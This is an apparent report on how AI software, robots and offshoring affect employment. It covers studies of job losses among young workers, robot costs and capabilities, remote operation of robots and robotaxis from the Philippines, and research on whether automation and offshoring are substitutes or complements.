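The best-known evidence of job losses comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). The paper uses monthly records on millions of workers, up to July 2025, from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follows employment in each group by age.

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment of young customer-service workers also fell, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed much less than employment.

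A struggling firm may hire fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore compared changes in employment among workers of the same age within the same firm. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. They revised the fall to 16 per cent in November 2025.

Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mostly use AI as an aid. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which beginners have little of.

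The dispute is mainly about timing. Advertisements for software jobs were already falling in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates were rising, and a change in American tax law had made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for cuts that affect every department equally, but not for cuts that fall mainly on junior programmers, which many technology companies might have made even without AI.

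Other studies found less change. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not shifting unusually fast. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but did find tentative signs that fewer young people were getting jobs in exposed occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects of AI in Denmark were smaller than 1 per cent. A large fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 could still be hard to see in such totals, because that age group is a small share of the workforce.

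Some of the missing jobs might also have gone abroad. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors checked for this by excluding occupations that people can do remotely, and the pattern remained. That makes offshoring unlikely to explain the whole result. But the check leaves out programmers, whose work is among the easiest to offshore, so it can't show whether junior programming jobs were automated, moved abroad or cut without being replaced.

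AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some exposed jobs, since the losses vary with how people use it and extend beyond technology companies. It is much less clear how much AI contributed to the fall in employment among young software developers, especially in 2022 and 2023, when the tools were weaker and the other causes were strongest.

### Which office jobs come next

Data entry and invoice processing are the most likely to be automated next. They score high on very different measures, their inputs are increasingly digital, and a firm can check the output against a bank balance or an order. Until recently, they were often hard to automate because clerks had to work across several programs that weren't designed to connect. AI agents can now operate such programs through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability. An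 agent with that score is useful but still needs supervision.

Payroll and bookkeeping clerks are nearly as exposed, as are agents who answer routine questions by chat or telephone. Junior programmers are also exposed, because tests can catch many of the software's mistakes, but firms may order many more programs if they become cheaper to build.

Accountants, underwriters and senior support staff are harder to replace, even though AI can do much of their work, because someone has to take responsibility for signing accounts or refusing a claim. Garg and colleagues give the example of engineering calculations, which software can do but a person with the authority to approve them must still sign off. Work that depends on trust or on facts nobody has written down is also harder to automate. For example, a support manager may know that an important client threatens to leave every December but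 never does.

Software can do only part of a job that involves handling objects as well as information, such as that of a receptionist who also accepts parcels. Most office jobs don't have this limit, so how soon software can do them depends on how quickly AI becomes good enough at the tasks involved.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks. It found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This suggests software will take over a little more of many office jobs each year, giving firms and workers some time to adjust.

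Gradual improvement in software can still change hiring suddenly. In the earlier example, AI broke even when it resolved 46 per cent of calls. A contractor whose software resolves 44 per cent has no reason to use it, but if the software resolved 50 per cent, the contractor would save money by sending every call to it first.

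## Which hands-on jobs can robots reach?

Software can log a parcel that arrives at a reception desk, but someone still has to carry it upstairs. Carrying a parcel takes less schooling than bookkeeping, yet machines have been slower to learn it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, when computers could already play draughts well but no machine could see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

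### Why physical work is harder

An invoice program reads much the same fields every time, but a robot that clears restaurant tables has to pick up glasses that are wet, half full or hidden behind a napkin, and each needs a slightly different grip. People adjust their grip using about 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. Most robots rely mainly on cameras, which show little about how hard a gripper is pressing or whether a glass has begun to slip.

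Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable record existed of how hands move and press, so robot developers have to create one. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movements. That is a lot for robotics, but 50 people working full time work about as many hours in a year.

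Robots' mistakes are also harder to undo. A firm can reverse a wrong refund, but not a burn from a dropped pan, so robots often work behind fences or slow down near people. The risk of injury also limits practice, which is slower for robots than for software. A robot learning to stack plates has to physically stack them on each attempt, and someone has to clear away any that break. Simulation is faster, but it models friction and soft materials only roughly.

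Finally, every site needs its own robot. Stocking shelves in a thousand shops takes a thousand robots, and each sits idle when there is nothing to stock.

### What robots do for pay

Robots work best where a firm can control their surroundings, so most of them are in factories. The counts below come from three publications by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body: *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) and the earlier *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. The driverless taxi figure comes from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

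| Type of robot | Latest count |
|---|---|
| Factory robots | 5 million in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 sold in 2025 |
| Professional cleaning robots | More than 25,000 sold in 2024 |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | About 4,000 in use in October 2026 |

The service-robot figures are rough. The 2025 numbers cover a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and the International Federation of Robotics advises against comparing one year's report with another's.

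Even factories still depend mostly on people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has one for every nine.

Warehouse robots more often move goods from place to place than pick them up. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots bring shelves to a person who picks out the item, because driving a shelf across a flat floor is much easier than grasping the varied items on it. In the United States, most firms that use transport robots now rent them, so they can try one without paying for it up front.

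Driverless taxis have come further than most robots that work in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

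Waymo's cars still meet situations for which they have no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). People also still do some of a taxi driver's other tasks, such as cleaning up after a sick passenger. Waymo employs people at depots to do this, and one of them describes the work in Reist (2026), *Cleaning Up Poop*.

Blinder put taxi drivers among the workers whose jobs were hardest to send abroad, but a job that is hard to offshore can still be automated. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo's self-driving taxis arrived, according to data from the analytics company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline, because drivers' earnings also depend on fares and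 the number of other drivers.

Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. The 7,000 sold in 2025 were less than 3 per cent of the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold that year. Buyers wanted them for commercial use, but the International Federation of Robotics says most applications are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. It also finds no strong business case for them yet, particularly in industry. Investors seem to be aware of this. Boston Dynamics, a leading American maker, has shelved plans to list its shares, and Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of humanoid companies to list, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

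A sale is weak evidence that a robot is doing someone's job, and a video is weaker still, because a robot that fails every third attempt can look flawless in a video of one success. Paid work over many months is better evidence. Agility Robotics, an American company, said in November 2025 that its humanoids had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had worked under contract since mid-2024. That averages only about 200 crates a day.

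### How one model learns many tasks

Engineers traditionally programmed a robot separately for each task. A vision-language-action model is a single program for many tasks. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements for the arm and gripper. Developers train it on recordings from many robots, places and tasks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can cope with a new setting after a few examples, or ideally none.

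The model in *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) has a typical design. It consists of Qwen3-VL, an existing model already trained to connect pictures with words, and an added part that produces movements. The added part starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of motions. Qwen3-VL supplies general knowledge, such as what a cup looks like, but the added part has to learn from robots how to pick one up.

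People provide many of the recordings by steering robots through the tasks. For *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), the company Robbyant trained a model on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot. It then trained the model on another 130 recordings of each task it would be tested on. At that rate, a hotel that wanted a robot to do 20 tasks would need 2,600 recordings, so "general" models still need a good deal of preparation.

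Tests from 2026 show how much depends on whether the model has practised the task.

| Test | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *RxBrain* (2026), real robot | Setting a table, practised | 97% |
| | Folding glasses and putting them away, practised | 95% |
| | Picking up rubbish, practised | 68% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite*, simulated kitchens | Single tasks seen in training | 80.8% |
| | Combined tasks seen in training | 60.0% |
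| | Combined tasks not seen in training | 30.6% |
| *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), simulation | Various tasks not seen in training | 24% |

The last row is for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that many researchers use for comparison. It could turn off a light and close a microwave without being trained on either task, but it failed to close a laptop or put an umbrella in a stand. Even on tasks it had been trained on, its results ranged from taking meat off a grill every time to never fitting a part onto a square peg.

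The choice of test affects measured success rates almost as much as the choice of robot. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) gave the π0.5 model 50 examples of each task in two sets of simulated tests. The model succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time on one set, but only 21.5 per cent on the pick-and-place tasks in the other. A company that quoted only the first figure would mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate.

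Results from real homes are scarcer. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. This matters because a cleaning company can't collect training data in every customer's house before it starts work. But the model had been trained on similar chores elsewhere, so the demonstration tested its ability to handle new homes more than new tasks.

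These tests measure success rates, not speed, so a robot that takes five times as long as a person can still score 97 per cent. But speed can improve quickly. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that letting robots learn from their own attempts, as well as from people's demonstrations, more than doubled the work they completed per hour on some of the company's hardest tasks.

### What an hour of robot work costs

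Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and works 12,000 hours over three years, or about 11 hours a day. The purchase price comes to $5 an hour. Upkeep at 20 per cent of the price each year adds $3. A remote helper who earns $8 an hour and looks after four robots adds $2. The total is $10 an hour. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it costs $20 to do what a person does in an hour.

In general, the cost of one human hour's worth of work is

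C = (P(1 + 3u)/H + w/n)/s

where P is the robot's price, u is yearly upkeep as a share of the price, H is the hours it works in three years, w is the helper's hourly wage, n is the number of robots per helper and s is the robot's speed compared with a person's. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time becomes twice as bad or twice as good.

| Assumption | Twice as bad | Twice as good |
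|---|---|---|
| Speed | $40 | $10 |
| Hours of work | $36 | $12 |
| Price | $36 | $12 |
| Upkeep | $26 | $17 |
| Robots per helper | $24 | $18 |

Speed matters most because it affects every cost. The robot saves money compared with a local cleaner who costs $30 an hour if it works at more than a third of human speed. To save money compared with a cleaner in Manila who costs $4 an hour, it would have to work more than two and a half times as fast as a person. Cheap local labour can therefore keep robots out of offices in Manila.

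A robot's hours of work probably vary more between customers than its speed does. At half speed, the robot needs nearly seven hours of work a day to undercut the $30 cleaner. An airport can easily provide that. A small office with two hours of cleaning a day would pay about $92 for the work a person does in an hour, if upkeep stayed the same. The office could share a robot with its neighbours, but someone would have to move it between buildings.

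The example leaves out the costs of installation, insurance and accidents. It also assumes that the helper can fix every problem remotely. If someone has to free a stuck robot by hand several times a day, the firm may still need a worker on site.

### Working through a robot from abroad

The remote helper can operate the robot from another country, so a firm can send part of an on-site job abroad.

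The best-known example is in Japan, where robot arms made by the Tokyo company Telexistence restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores. The robots work by themselves most of the time, while about 60 people in Manila, employed by a partner company, Astro Robotics, monitor them around the clock. If a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover it, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

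Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that operators step in about 4 per cent of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month. By comparison, Japan's minimum wage comes to nearly $2,400 a month (Holistic News, *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*). Each operator can monitor up to 50 robots, according to RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025).

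The average is probably lower than 50 robots per worker. Sixty people each working 40 hours a week can fill about 14 posts around the clock, so if there are 300 robots, each post would cover about 21. The total of 300 is also uncertain. Rest of World counted more than 300 shops, which matches the plan for 300 described at the launch in *Restocking robots deployed in 300 Japanese convenience stores* (Oitzman, 2022). But job advertisements, including Telexistence's *VR Operator* and Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator*, mention only "over 100 stores", perhaps because the companies wrote them earlier.

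Waymo also uses staff in the Philippines, who advise its cars but do not drive them. When a car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a request to a person, whose advice it can reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such people on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

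| | Who can help from a distance | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Telexistence's shop robots | Operators in Manila | Control the arm directly |
| Waymo | Staff in the Philippines and the United States | Give advice; only a US team can move a stopped car |
| Tesla | Staff in the United States | Drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour |

The information on Tesla comes from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven driverless-car companies. It found that only Waymo had helpers overseas, who made up half its remote staff. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in, so outsiders can't tell how independent the cars are.

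Delay explains part of the difference between shops and roads. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and its staff abroad, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. A car at 30 miles an hour covers more than three metres while the picture travels to Manila, and as much again while an instruction comes back. The delay matters less in a shop, where a dropped can stays where it is until the robot picks it up. Staff abroad can therefore control a machine directly if the task can wait half a second, and for some tasks that can't wait, they can still give advice while the machine controls itself.

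A remote helper's advice can still be dangerous. American investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car wrong information. Senator Edward J. Markey's office uses the case to argue against overseas staff, but its report does not establish where the helper was or whether delay contributed. Markey, a critic of the industry, planned to introduce a bill to set standards for where helpers can work, according to his office.

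A ban on overseas helpers would cost Waymo little. Suppose a helper costs $26 an hour in the United States and $10 in the Philippines, like the call-centre seats in the earlier example. If half of the 70 people on duty are abroad, Waymo saves about $4.9 million a year, or 24 cents a ride at February's rate of 400,000 rides a week. Shop robots depend more on low foreign wages because the work they replace is cheaper and each operator looks after fewer machines.

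### A stage or a lasting form of offshoring?

Operators may be training their own replacements, which would make remote operation a step toward full automation. Whenever someone in Manila recovers a can, the robot records a solution to a problem it couldn't solve, and developers can use these recordings to improve the model. Telexistence plans to use data from its shop robots to build humanoids with Seven-Eleven Japan, which has more than 20,000 stores. Remote operation could also lead to automation in Shenzhen, where, according to the University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, workers in headsets control humanoids meant for factories and shops.

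Others see a new export industry. Astro Robotics' founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, says Japanese shops struggle to find people to stack shelves, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. Japan's population is ageing and the country has resisted large-scale immigration, so demand for such work may last. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) describes the company's original purpose as letting Filipinos work in Japan without moving there.

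Both can be true, because the number of operators depends on how many robots there are as well as how often each one needs help. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026. It would need the same number of operators as before if each could look after five times as many cars by then, and more if the cars improved more slowly than the fleet grew.

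Remote operation is probably temporary for any one task, because a robot that keeps needing help with the same thing gives its developers both the data and a reason to fix the problem. Remote operating could last much longer as an occupation if firms keep sending robots into new places. It is unlikely to employ many people compared with call centres, because it saves money mainly when one person can look after several robots. In the cost example, an operator who controls a single robot all day raises the cost from $20 to $32, which is more than the local cleaner charges.

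Where remote operation is profitable, robots and foreign workers are complements, meaning that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. If shop robots became cheaper, Telexistence's customers would use more of them in place of shelf stackers in Tokyo, and so would buy more hours of work in Manila.

### Which jobs come first and last

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), the economist Michael Webb measured occupations' exposure to robots. He extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "clean" and "floor", from the titles of robot patents and from the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation scores high if its tasks contain pairs that are common in the patents.

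Forklift drivers, crane operators, elevator installers and janitors were among the workers most exposed to robots, while payroll clerks and members of the clergy were among the least. Exposure was highest for men, young workers and people without a high-school diploma. Compared with an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure, one at the 75th percentile lost 9 to 18 per cent of its share of employment within an industry between 1980 and 2010, and its wages fell by 8 to 14 per cent.

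Those falls suggest that the measure has some validity, although trade with China also hurt some of the same workers. The ranking of individual jobs is less reliable, because patents show what inventors are trying to build, not what works or what customers will pay for. Elevator installers work in cramped shafts that differ from building to building, which Frey and Osborne counted among the hardest conditions for a machine. The installers' high score may reflect vocabulary their work shares with patents more than any robot's ability to replace them.

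Sales and test results give a more believable order. Repetitive factory work and moving goods across warehouse floors come first, because firms already buy large numbers of robots for both. Taxi driving is next, in cities where robotaxi companies have permission to operate. Cleaning robots mostly clean floors, so they can do much of a janitor's work in an airport, but not the toilets, desks or stairs. Robots can stock shelves where the items are as uniform as drink cans.

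Kitchen work and cleaning hotel rooms will probably take longer, because they involve many objects and combinations of tasks, and success rates fell to about 30 per cent in those conditions. Plumbers and electricians who repair old buildings should be among the last. Each job is different, much of the work is in tight spaces, and a robot that spent most of the day in a van would work too few hours to pay for itself. Care of small children and frail people also comes late, because an accident could be terrible and many families would want a person even if the robot worked well.

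Forecasts for the next few years are fairly modest. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 per cent a year after 2026. The federation represents the robot industry, so it has no obvious reason to underestimate growth.

Longer-range forecasts differ widely. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected machines to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and to do the same in retail sales by 2031 and in surgery by 2053. In the group's 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily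 on the wording.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much money investors spend, because their developers train them mainly on video and collect little data on touch. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that companies would ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035. Shipments would have to grow by about 70 per cent a year to reach that figure from 7,000 in 2025. If each robot worked 4,000 hours a year at half human speed, it would do about as much as one full-time employee. The 1.4 million robots would then do the work of about 1.4 million people, which is fewer than the United States now employs as janitors.

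## Are the same jobs open to both?

Offshoring and automation can substitute for each other only in jobs open to both, so it matters how many such jobs there are. Bookkeepers, for example, compete with both software and cheaper workers abroad, while electricians so far compete with neither.

The trade economist Richard Baldwin argues that service workers will face competition from automation and offshoring at once, a combination he calls "globotics", from globalisation and robotics. The robots are mostly software, such as chatbots, and the globalisation is telemigration, or remote work from abroad. Earlier machines mainly replaced manual work, but machine learning is a better substitute for the people Baldwin calls "head workers". Online freelancing was an $82 billion industry by the time his book *The Globotics Upheaval* came out in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum (2019).

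Workers can face offshoring and automation at the same time, whether the two are substitutes or complements. *Covid 19, globotics, and development*, an article from the Belgian research institute CERIS, describes telemigration (remote work for employers in other countries) as expanding while firms in rich countries replace staff in India with chatbots.

### The globotics chart

To see which jobs are open to both offshoring and automation, Baldwin and Okubo charted 38 groups of occupations. The horizontal scale is Frey and Osborne's estimate of how likely a job is to be automated, and the vertical scale is Dingel and Neiman's measure of whether people could do it from home. Lines at the average of each scale divide the chart into four sections. The examples on the left of the table below probably belong in these sections, judging by the two measures.

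| | Harder than average to automate | Easier than average to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier than average to do remotely** | Teachers, lawyers | General clerks, operators of office equipment |
| **Harder than average to do remotely** | Nurses, doctors | Cooks, cleaners, factory workers |

The top right group has 11.7 million American jobs, about 10 per cent of those on the chart, and the bottom right group has 20.7 million. The other roughly 85 million jobs are harder than average to automate.

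The group of 20.7 million jobs in Baldwin and Okubo's working paper is almost certainly easy to automate but hard to do remotely, although the paper labels it the other way round. The group includes 6.6 million jobs cooking and serving food and 5.4 million in carrying, cleaning and packing. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that nobody in food preparation, cleaning or construction could work from home, and almost nobody in factories or transport. Frey and Osborne thought many of the jobs in the group were easy to automate.

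Other entries in the table are also odd. The mislabelled group contains 2.5 million accountancy clerks, even though Blinder thought bookkeeping was easy to send abroad. It includes only 200,000 construction and mining jobs, although the United States has several million. Many jobs probably dropped out when Baldwin and Okubo matched American occupations to Japanese categories.

The figure of 11.7 million is also uncertain because Dingel and Neiman's formula misclassifies some jobs. The figure includes 4.6 million operators of office equipment, 1.8 million sales clerks and 1.4 million outdoor service workers. The formula implies that people could operate office machines or work as couriers from home, but the two economists decided the opposite when they rated each occupation by hand. The formula also wrongly rules out remote work for some jobs, for example telephone operators. The number of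 American jobs open to both offshoring and automation could therefore be well above or below 11.7 million.

### Why the chart shows no clear pattern

The chart shows no clear correlation between the two scales across occupations. Baldwin and Okubo take this as a sign that automation and remote work are neither substitutes nor complements across the economy as a whole. But the chart shows only what is technically possible, and a bank can still replace its clerks in Manila with software, regardless of how other occupations, such as cooks and teachers, score.

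The lack of a pattern probably comes from Frey and Osborne's scores, which cover software and robots together. A cook and a data entry clerk can both count as easy to automate, even though only the clerk can work remotely. If the scores were separate, the jobs software could automate would probably be the ones people can do remotely, while the jobs robots could automate would mostly be ones they can't.

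Scores for 21 groups of European occupations support this. In *On the Employment Consequences of Automation and Offshoring*, Faia, Laffitte and colleagues rate each group by how routine its work is, as a measure of automatability, and by Blinder and Krueger's measure of offshorability. Among the ten groups of managers, professionals and clerks, the correlation between the two is 0.56, so more routine office jobs also tend to be easier to offshore. Adding five groups that mostly work on site, including drivers, builders and cleaners, makes the correlation slightly negative (−0.14). Ten groups are too few for a precise figure, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

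The scores also depend on the country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average occupation scores 0.51 for automatability in the United States but 0.32 in Japan. Office jobs score about the same in both countries. Legal work appears much easier to automate in Japan than in the United States, and much harder to do remotely.

### What Japanese workers reported

Baldwin and Okubo also looked at which technologies people used. Okubo and NIRA, a Japanese research institute, surveyed about 10,000 workers in each of seven waves from March 2020 to June 2022, and 3,162 people answered all seven. The first wave came just before Japan's first Covid-19 state of emergency. The share of people teleworking rose from 6 per cent before the pandemic to a peak of 25 per cent in 2020, then settled at about 16–17 per cent.

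The survey asked about 16 kinds of software. Some, such as Zoom, Slack and Dropbox, help people work remotely. Baldwin and Okubo counted two kinds as task automation: robotic process automation, which copies data between programs as a clerk would, and "contactless" technology such as automated checkouts. They classed most of the rest as office management software, such as programs for attendance, personnel records and accounts.

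In 2020, the occupations that used the most telework software also used the most automation software, with IT engineers and researchers at the top. Over the next two years, task automation grew more in occupations where the use of telework software grew more. The pandemic had forced firms to adopt telework but not automation, so Baldwin and Okubo take this as a sign that the two are complements. They reason that if the two were substitutes, firms would have automated less where telework rose most.

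Management software showed almost no relation to telework software, and a slightly negative one when an unusual occupation, transport and post clerks, was excluded. Baldwin and Okubo call this weak evidence of substitution. They suggest that a firm needs less software for managing staff when fewer of them are in the office. But the category also includes accounting programs, which do some of a bookkeeper's work, so the negative relation may matter more than their explanation implies.

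When surveyed in September 2021, 20 per cent of workers in the median occupation expected to be able to telework in future, and 18 per cent expected AI or robots to assist or replace them. The correlation between the two shares across occupations was 0.86, so occupations where more workers expected telework also tended to be those where more expected AI or robots to assist or replace them.

### Does this make them complements?

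Most of the telework in the survey was done in Japan for Japanese employers. An accountant in Osaka who works from home earns about the same as she did in the office, so her firm gains none of the wage savings that make offshoring attractive. The survey also asked workers a much more relevant question, whether overseas companies would take over some of their tasks, but Baldwin and Okubo do not report the answers.

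Firms may also have bought both kinds of software for the same reason. When offices closed, nobody could reach the paper invoices, so firms had to digitise them. Either a clerk at home or a program could then process them. Purchases of both kinds would rise together even if each automation program reduced the clerk's hours.

Comparing whole occupations can also hide substitution at the level of firms. Suppose 30 per cent of firms that employ clerks buy telework software, a different 30 per cent buy automation software, and restaurants buy neither. Clerks then score high on both measures and cooks score low. The two scores have a perfect positive correlation across these occupations, although no firm has bought both types of software and each buyer may have chosen one instead of the other.

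Baldwin and Okubo had no data on prices, so they used the correlation between purchases as a stand-in. They also had no pre-pandemic figure for automation software, because the survey first covered it in mid-2020. Firms that rushed to automate in the first months of the pandemic therefore already had the software when the comparison began.

The answers about expectations come only from people who still had jobs. If AI halved the number of clerks and the rest teleworked and used AI every day, the survey would show a strong positive correlation. Combining "assist" with "replace" is also a problem, because someone who expects AI to draft emails counts the same as someone who expects to lose a job to it.

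The technology has also changed since the last wave, which was five months before the release of ChatGPT. Robotic process automation can't hold a conversation or work out what an unclear email means, so firms that used it still needed clerks for unusual cases. AI agents can now handle many of those cases, so a finding about the older software may not apply to agents.

The survey shows that firms were willing to expand telework and automation in the same occupations. Baldwin and Okubo expect automation to have a mixed effect on offshoring. In a 2024 article, *Software automation and teleworkers as complements and substitutes*, they write that generative AI is replacing some low-end call-centre workers abroad but can help other offshore workers provide better service.

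### Studies that estimate both together

European labour statistics cover a longer period and allow a direct comparison of automation and offshoring. From 1993 to 2010, well-paid and badly paid jobs in 16 Western European countries grew at the expense of middle-paid ones, a pattern economists call job polarisation. In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) tried to work out how much of this came from automation and how much from offshoring.

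They estimated how hours worked changed in occupations that were more routine or more offshorable, after allowing for each industry's output and costs. The table shows the effect of scoring one standard deviation above average on either measure, which puts an occupation above roughly five sixths of the others. The two columns come from slightly different versions of the model.

| | Yearly effect on hours, estimated separately | Yearly effect on hours, estimated together |
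|---|---|---|
| More routine | −0.9% | −1.1% |
| More offshorable | −0.4% | +0.2%, not clearly different from zero |

Offshorability seems to reduce employment only when the model leaves out routine work. Scores for offshorability and routine work have a correlation of 0.46, so if a model includes only one of them, its estimated effect includes some of the other's. Over 17 years, a loss of 1.1 per cent a year leaves an occupation with about 17 per cent fewer hours than it would otherwise have had.

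Goos and colleagues have good evidence that routine work predicted job losses better than offshorability did. Their finding is weaker evidence that machines replaced more people than foreign workers did, because tasks that follow written rules are also easier to send abroad, so the routine score probably captures some offshoring too.

In an earlier version of the paper, Goos and colleagues (2011) did find a role for offshoring, though a smaller one than for automation. They counted which occupations appeared in 415 news reports of European companies moving work abroad, such as an Austrian factory that moved its production of car seat belts to the Czech Republic and Poland. Machine operators appeared most often, followed by plant operators and office clerks. The European results are therefore mainly about factories, where the machines that replaced people were often physical.

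Faia and colleagues tested whether the effect of automation depends on how offshorable a job is. In 13 European countries, hours fell between 1995 and 2010 in the more routine occupations, but only if those occupations were also easy to offshore. Among jobs that were hard to offshore, the change in hours did not depend on how routine the work was.

One interpretation is that jobs suffer most when they are open to both offshoring and automation. Another is that the measure of automatability works badly for on-site jobs. Drivers score the same as plant operators for routine work, although no company ran a driverless taxi service in 2010. Cleaners score nearly as high. These jobs may have survived because machines couldn't yet do them, rather than because companies couldn't send them abroad.

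Faia and colleagues focus on how firms match workers to jobs. They argue that automation makes finding the right person more important. If a drill in an automated chip factory slips out of line, it can ruin 40 processors a second, so the factory needs someone who knows that particular machine. Firms then search longer before hiring, and more people are out of work in the meantime. Offshoring should have the opposite effect, because a firm can split up a job and send abroad the parts its workers at home do less well.

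The data partly fit this theory. In occupations one standard deviation more routine than average, the share of workers with far less schooling than their peers fell by 0.44 percentage points between 1998 and 2010, relative to other occupations. In more offshorable occupations, it rose by 0.27 points. Unemployment lasted longer in more routine occupations, but the evidence that it became shorter in more offshorable ones was weak.

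If the theory is right, automation and offshoring push employment at home in opposite directions through hiring, but other effects can outweigh this one. In the full model, employment first rises and then falls as either automation or offshoring spreads, according to a summary from CEPR, a network of economists.

The results for Japan were different again. In *Automation and offshoring on wage inequality in Japan*, Kikuchi (2024) divided full-time workers into 1,504 groups by region, sex, age and education, and estimated each group's exposure to automation and to offshoring. He found no link between automation and changes in pay. From 1995 to 2018, hourly pay grew faster in groups more exposed to offshoring. These groups had tended to earn less to begin with.

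The rise in average pay may not mean that low-paid workers got raises. Their employment rate fell, and a group's average pay rises when its worst-paid members lose their jobs. By contrast, employment rates rose in groups more exposed to automation. Kikuchi measured offshoring by manufacturers' use of foreign parts and materials, so these results may not apply to IT or call centres.

These studies compare how different kinds of exposure correlated with changes in jobs and pay. None of them tracks what firms did when software or foreign labour became cheaper, so they cannot show whether the two are price substitutes, that is, whether firms use less of one when the other gets cheaper.

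### Twelve occupations compared

The table below rates software and robots separately. "Most" means that offshoring or current technology could take over most of an occupation's ordinary work, whether or not that would save money. The ratings are rough judgements based on the measures and test results discussed so far and the practical limits on each job.

| Occupation | Offshoring | Software | Robots | Reason |
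|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Most | Most | None | Code can be sent anywhere, and tests catch many mistakes |
| Call-centre agent | Most | Most | None | Calls and records are digital, but some disputes need judgement |
| Bookkeeper | Most | Most | None | Records are digital, and a firm can check them against bank balances |
| Contract lawyer | Some | Some | None | Drafting is remote work, but someone must know local law and take responsibility |
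| Radiologist | Some | Some | Little | Scans can be sent abroad or read by software, but licensing rules limit who can sign the report |
| Nurse | Little | Little | Little | Most care happens at the bedside, though software can help with records |
| Electrician | None | Little | Little | Every building is different, and much of the work is in tight spaces |
| Warehouse picker | Little | Little | Some | Robots can bring the shelves, but grasping varied items is harder |
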